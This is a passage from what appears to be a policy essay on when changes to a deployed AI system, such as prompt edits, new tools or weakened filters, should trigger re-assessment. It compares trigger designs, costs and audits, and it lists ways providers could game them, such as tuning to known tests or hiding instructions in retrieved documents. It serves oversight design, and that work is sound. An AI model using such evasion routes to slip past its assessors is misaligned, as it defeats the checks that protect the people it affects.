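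Suppose the hospital's assessment has five parts and costs €30,000 (an invented figure), and the hospital then adds a line to the prompt asking for shorter answers.

| Evidence | Full cost | Depends mainly on | Response to the new prompt | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and omissions | €6,000 | Model, prompt, documents | Test again | €6,000 |
| Results for groups of patients | €7,000 | Model, prompt, documents | Test again | €7,000 |
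| Security | €8,000 | Tools, permissions, prompt | A person reviews it | €500 |
| Speed and reliability | €4,000 | Serving software, hardware | None | €0 |
| Trial of how clinicians catch errors | €5,000 | Screen design, form of answers | A person reviews it | €500 |
| **Total** | **€30,000** | | | **€14,000** |

Over a year, 35 of the hospital's 50 changes might need only a log entry and an automatic test costing €200, 12 might need partial re-testing at €14,000 each, and three might need a full re-assessment at €30,000 each. The total would be €265,000, less than a fifth of the €1.5 million it would cost to re-assess all 50 fully. That is still a lot for a hospital to spend on one assistant. The hospital could save more by releasing some changes together and testing the combination once.

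*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a similar approach for robots. Developers would analyse the impact of every safety-relevant change, run targeted tests after minor ones and repeat the evaluation after major ones, without recertifying the whole robot each time.

Partial re-testing depends on knowing which parts of a system a change affects. In a system like ChatEHR, where the length of the patient's record determines which model answers a question, a longer prompt could leave too little room for some records and force the software to handle them differently. An engineer who assumes that prompt length can't affect the choice of model might miss this. *R-BED* limits how long such a mistake can last by giving each piece of evidence a review date and, optionally, an expiry date. Because partial tests can miss these mistakes, an occasional full set of tests is still necessary,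 even if every partial one has gone well.

### Vague triggers

Abraham and Bucknall complain that regulators rarely tie terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" to clear thresholds for behaviour. Kwon and Casper see the same problem in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code ties new assessments to changes in capability instead of fixed dates, which follows the risk more closely but gives developers more discretion.

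A company with a launch next week has an obvious reason to judge a change immaterial. The rule also puts careful providers at a disadvantage, since one might spend €30,000 on a re-assessment that a rival avoids by interpreting "material" more narrowly.

This objection is hard to answer because more precise rules have their own problems. The one-third compute threshold is precise, but no configuration change can cross it. CERRE also warns against rigid criteria that soon fall behind the technology.

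Regulators can still narrow providers' discretion. They could require each provider to write down its criteria before it makes a change, and to have someone outside the product team apply them. An authority will want to examine the decisions not to reassess, so the provider should record them as carefully as its decisions to reassess. Official examples would also help. CERRE wants the Commission to write them for engineers and product teams as much as for lawyers, which makes sense because engineers usually know about a new setting long before lawyers do.

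### Five designs compared

Regulators could build a trigger in at least five ways.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Who bears the cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of reportable changes | Edits to listed components, even if nobody knows their effect | Unlisted components and agents that drift without an edit | Providers keep the records and regulators read them | Make the same change in an unlisted place |
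| Measured-effect threshold | Large effects, whatever caused them | Rare failures and effects outside the tests | Whoever has to test each change | Tune the system to the known tests |
| Pre-approved range of settings | Settings outside the tested limits | Errors in the original tests and new conditions of use | Providers, mostly before the first release | Win approval for a wide or vague range |
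| Periodic review of accumulated changes | Small changes that add up | Harm between reviews | All providers, even those that changed little | Make a change after one review and undo it before the next |
| Notice followed by audit | Missing or false reports | Harm that occurs before the audit | Auditors or regulators, and people harmed in the meantime | Send large numbers of uninformative notices |

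Abraham and Bucknall propose a list of components as one part of a system with three kinds of trigger. Providers would have to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, inference budget or tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens). A change to a listed component would not by itself require testing. This would improve on current practice. Of the nine model providers Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight published release notes, but only two explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety.

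A list works best if it describes what a component does as well as naming it. Suppose the retailer has to report edits to its recruitment tool's system prompt. It could instead put the instruction to prefer uninterrupted employment in a style guide that the tool retrieves for each application. This would change the shortlist in the same way as editing the prompt. A list that covered "anything that gives the model instructions" would include the style guide.

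The other two triggers in Abraham and Bucknall's system depend on measured effects. A provider would have to fully re-evaluate the system if a change moved benchmark scores or refusals beyond a set limit, or gave the system a new dangerous ability. If the provider detected only a general shift in behaviour across a large set of prompts, it would update its documentation. The different duties make sense because a shift in behaviour, such as using longer sentences, doesn't necessarily make an assistant more dangerous. Abraham and Bucknall treat their numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count.

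Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that providers may improve their results on the official tests while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Regulators could rotate the tests or let qualified outsiders use private ones, though neither would solve the problem completely. Outsiders also need permission to test, and six of the nine providers sampled had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it by banning competitive uses. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. Without such protection, a measured threshold would rely mostly on providers' own reports.

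A pre-approved range avoids much of this argument, because the provider and the assessor settle the limits before anyone proposes a particular change. The FDA's change control plans are the most developed example. The main weakness is that the provider may set the range too wide, which an assessor can discourage with spot checks. If a provider claims that all 729 combinations of a recruitment tool's settings are acceptable but 10% of them fail, testing 20 combinations at random has about an 88% chance of finding a failure.

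CERRE wants most routine updates to stay outside the rules, but accepts that a permissive approach could undermine them. It therefore suggests that the AI Office could have providers check periodically whether a series of updates, each too small to count as a substantial modification, together amount to one. CERRE says the benefit of these checks should be weighed against the extra compliance burden.

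The burden could be fairly light, because reviewers would first check only whether the system had moved too far from its assessed version. The provider would need a full re-assessment only if it had. The interval between reviews is harder to choose. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it lasts six months on average before an annual review and about six weeks before a quarterly one. Reviewers should also compare the assessed version with a copy from a randomly chosen past date, so that a provider can't pass by restoring its old settings just before the review.

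Under the last design, notice followed by audit, companies can act quickly because nobody has to approve a change in advance. Its success depends on whether cheating pays. Suppose a company saves €14,000 by skipping a test and an auditor examines 2% of all changes. A company that considers only money will skip the test unless the penalty is above €14,000 ÷ 0.02 = €700,000. According to Mills, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for many violations, so the law permits a large enough penalty. But an authority seems unlikely to impose €700,000 for one missing test that turned out not to matter.

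Auditors also have to know that the system they are examining is the one described in the documents. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers lets an outsider verify this. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence. The study relied on public documents and ordinary access, so providers may keep better records internally. The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a content hash, a fingerprint calculated from the files that changes if they do, and keeps old versions available. An auditor would want similar fingerprints for the prompt, the filters and the settings.

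A combination is better than any of these alone. Providers would log changes to a broad list of components and run a fixed automatic test after each one. They could use pre-approved ranges for settings they expect to adjust often, and would carry out a larger re-assessment when the test result or the nature of the change called for it. An annual comparison with the assessed version would catch losses that accumulate over many changes, and random audits would discourage false records. Most changes would then need only a log entry and the automatic test, with larger re-assessments limited to a few cases a year.

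### Proposed responses to seven changes

The table applies this approach to a system that has already passed an assessment and could seriously hurt someone if it failed. It assumes the earlier assessment did not cover the new setting, unless the last column indicates otherwise. The responses are judgements about good practice, not statements of existing law. A provider may have to do more under the AI Act, the FDA's rules or its own safety framework.

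| Change | Proposed response | Reason | What could alter the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording fix in the system prompt | Run the fixed automatic test and update the record | Most such edits are harmless, but a short instruction can lower performance unnoticed | If the wording acts as a safeguard, test that safeguard before release |
| Higher reasoning budget | Test the affected abilities at the new budget before release | The effect can be negligible in medical conversations and very large in hacking | If scores are near a dangerous level or still rising steeply, carry out a full re-assessment |
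| New tool | Before release, reassess every claim the tool could affect, including security | A tool gives the system new actions and attackers a new way in, and can multiply the effect of a larger budget | If the tool can act without a person's approval, carry out a full re-assessment |
| New retrieval source | Test questions that draw on the source, including cases where its documents conflict with others | A model can cause harm by faithfully repeating a bad document | If the source extends the system to new people or purposes, carry out a full re-assessment |
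| Lower precision | Run both versions on the same cases, with a tolerance fixed beforehand, and check important subgroups | A stable average can hide many changed answers, and the number of bits doesn't reliably predict the damage | If the loss exceeds the tolerance, keep the old precision or treat the system as having a new model |
| Weakened filter | Before release, fully reassess the risks that the filter controls, and notify the regulator | The filter was part of the reason for accepting those risks | If earlier tests found the system safe with no filter at all, a log entry and a short test are enough |
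| Urgent safety patch | Release it after short checks, notify the regulator and finish the tests within two weeks | Waiting leaves people exposed to a known danger | If the release contains anything besides the fix, send the extra changes through the ordinary process |
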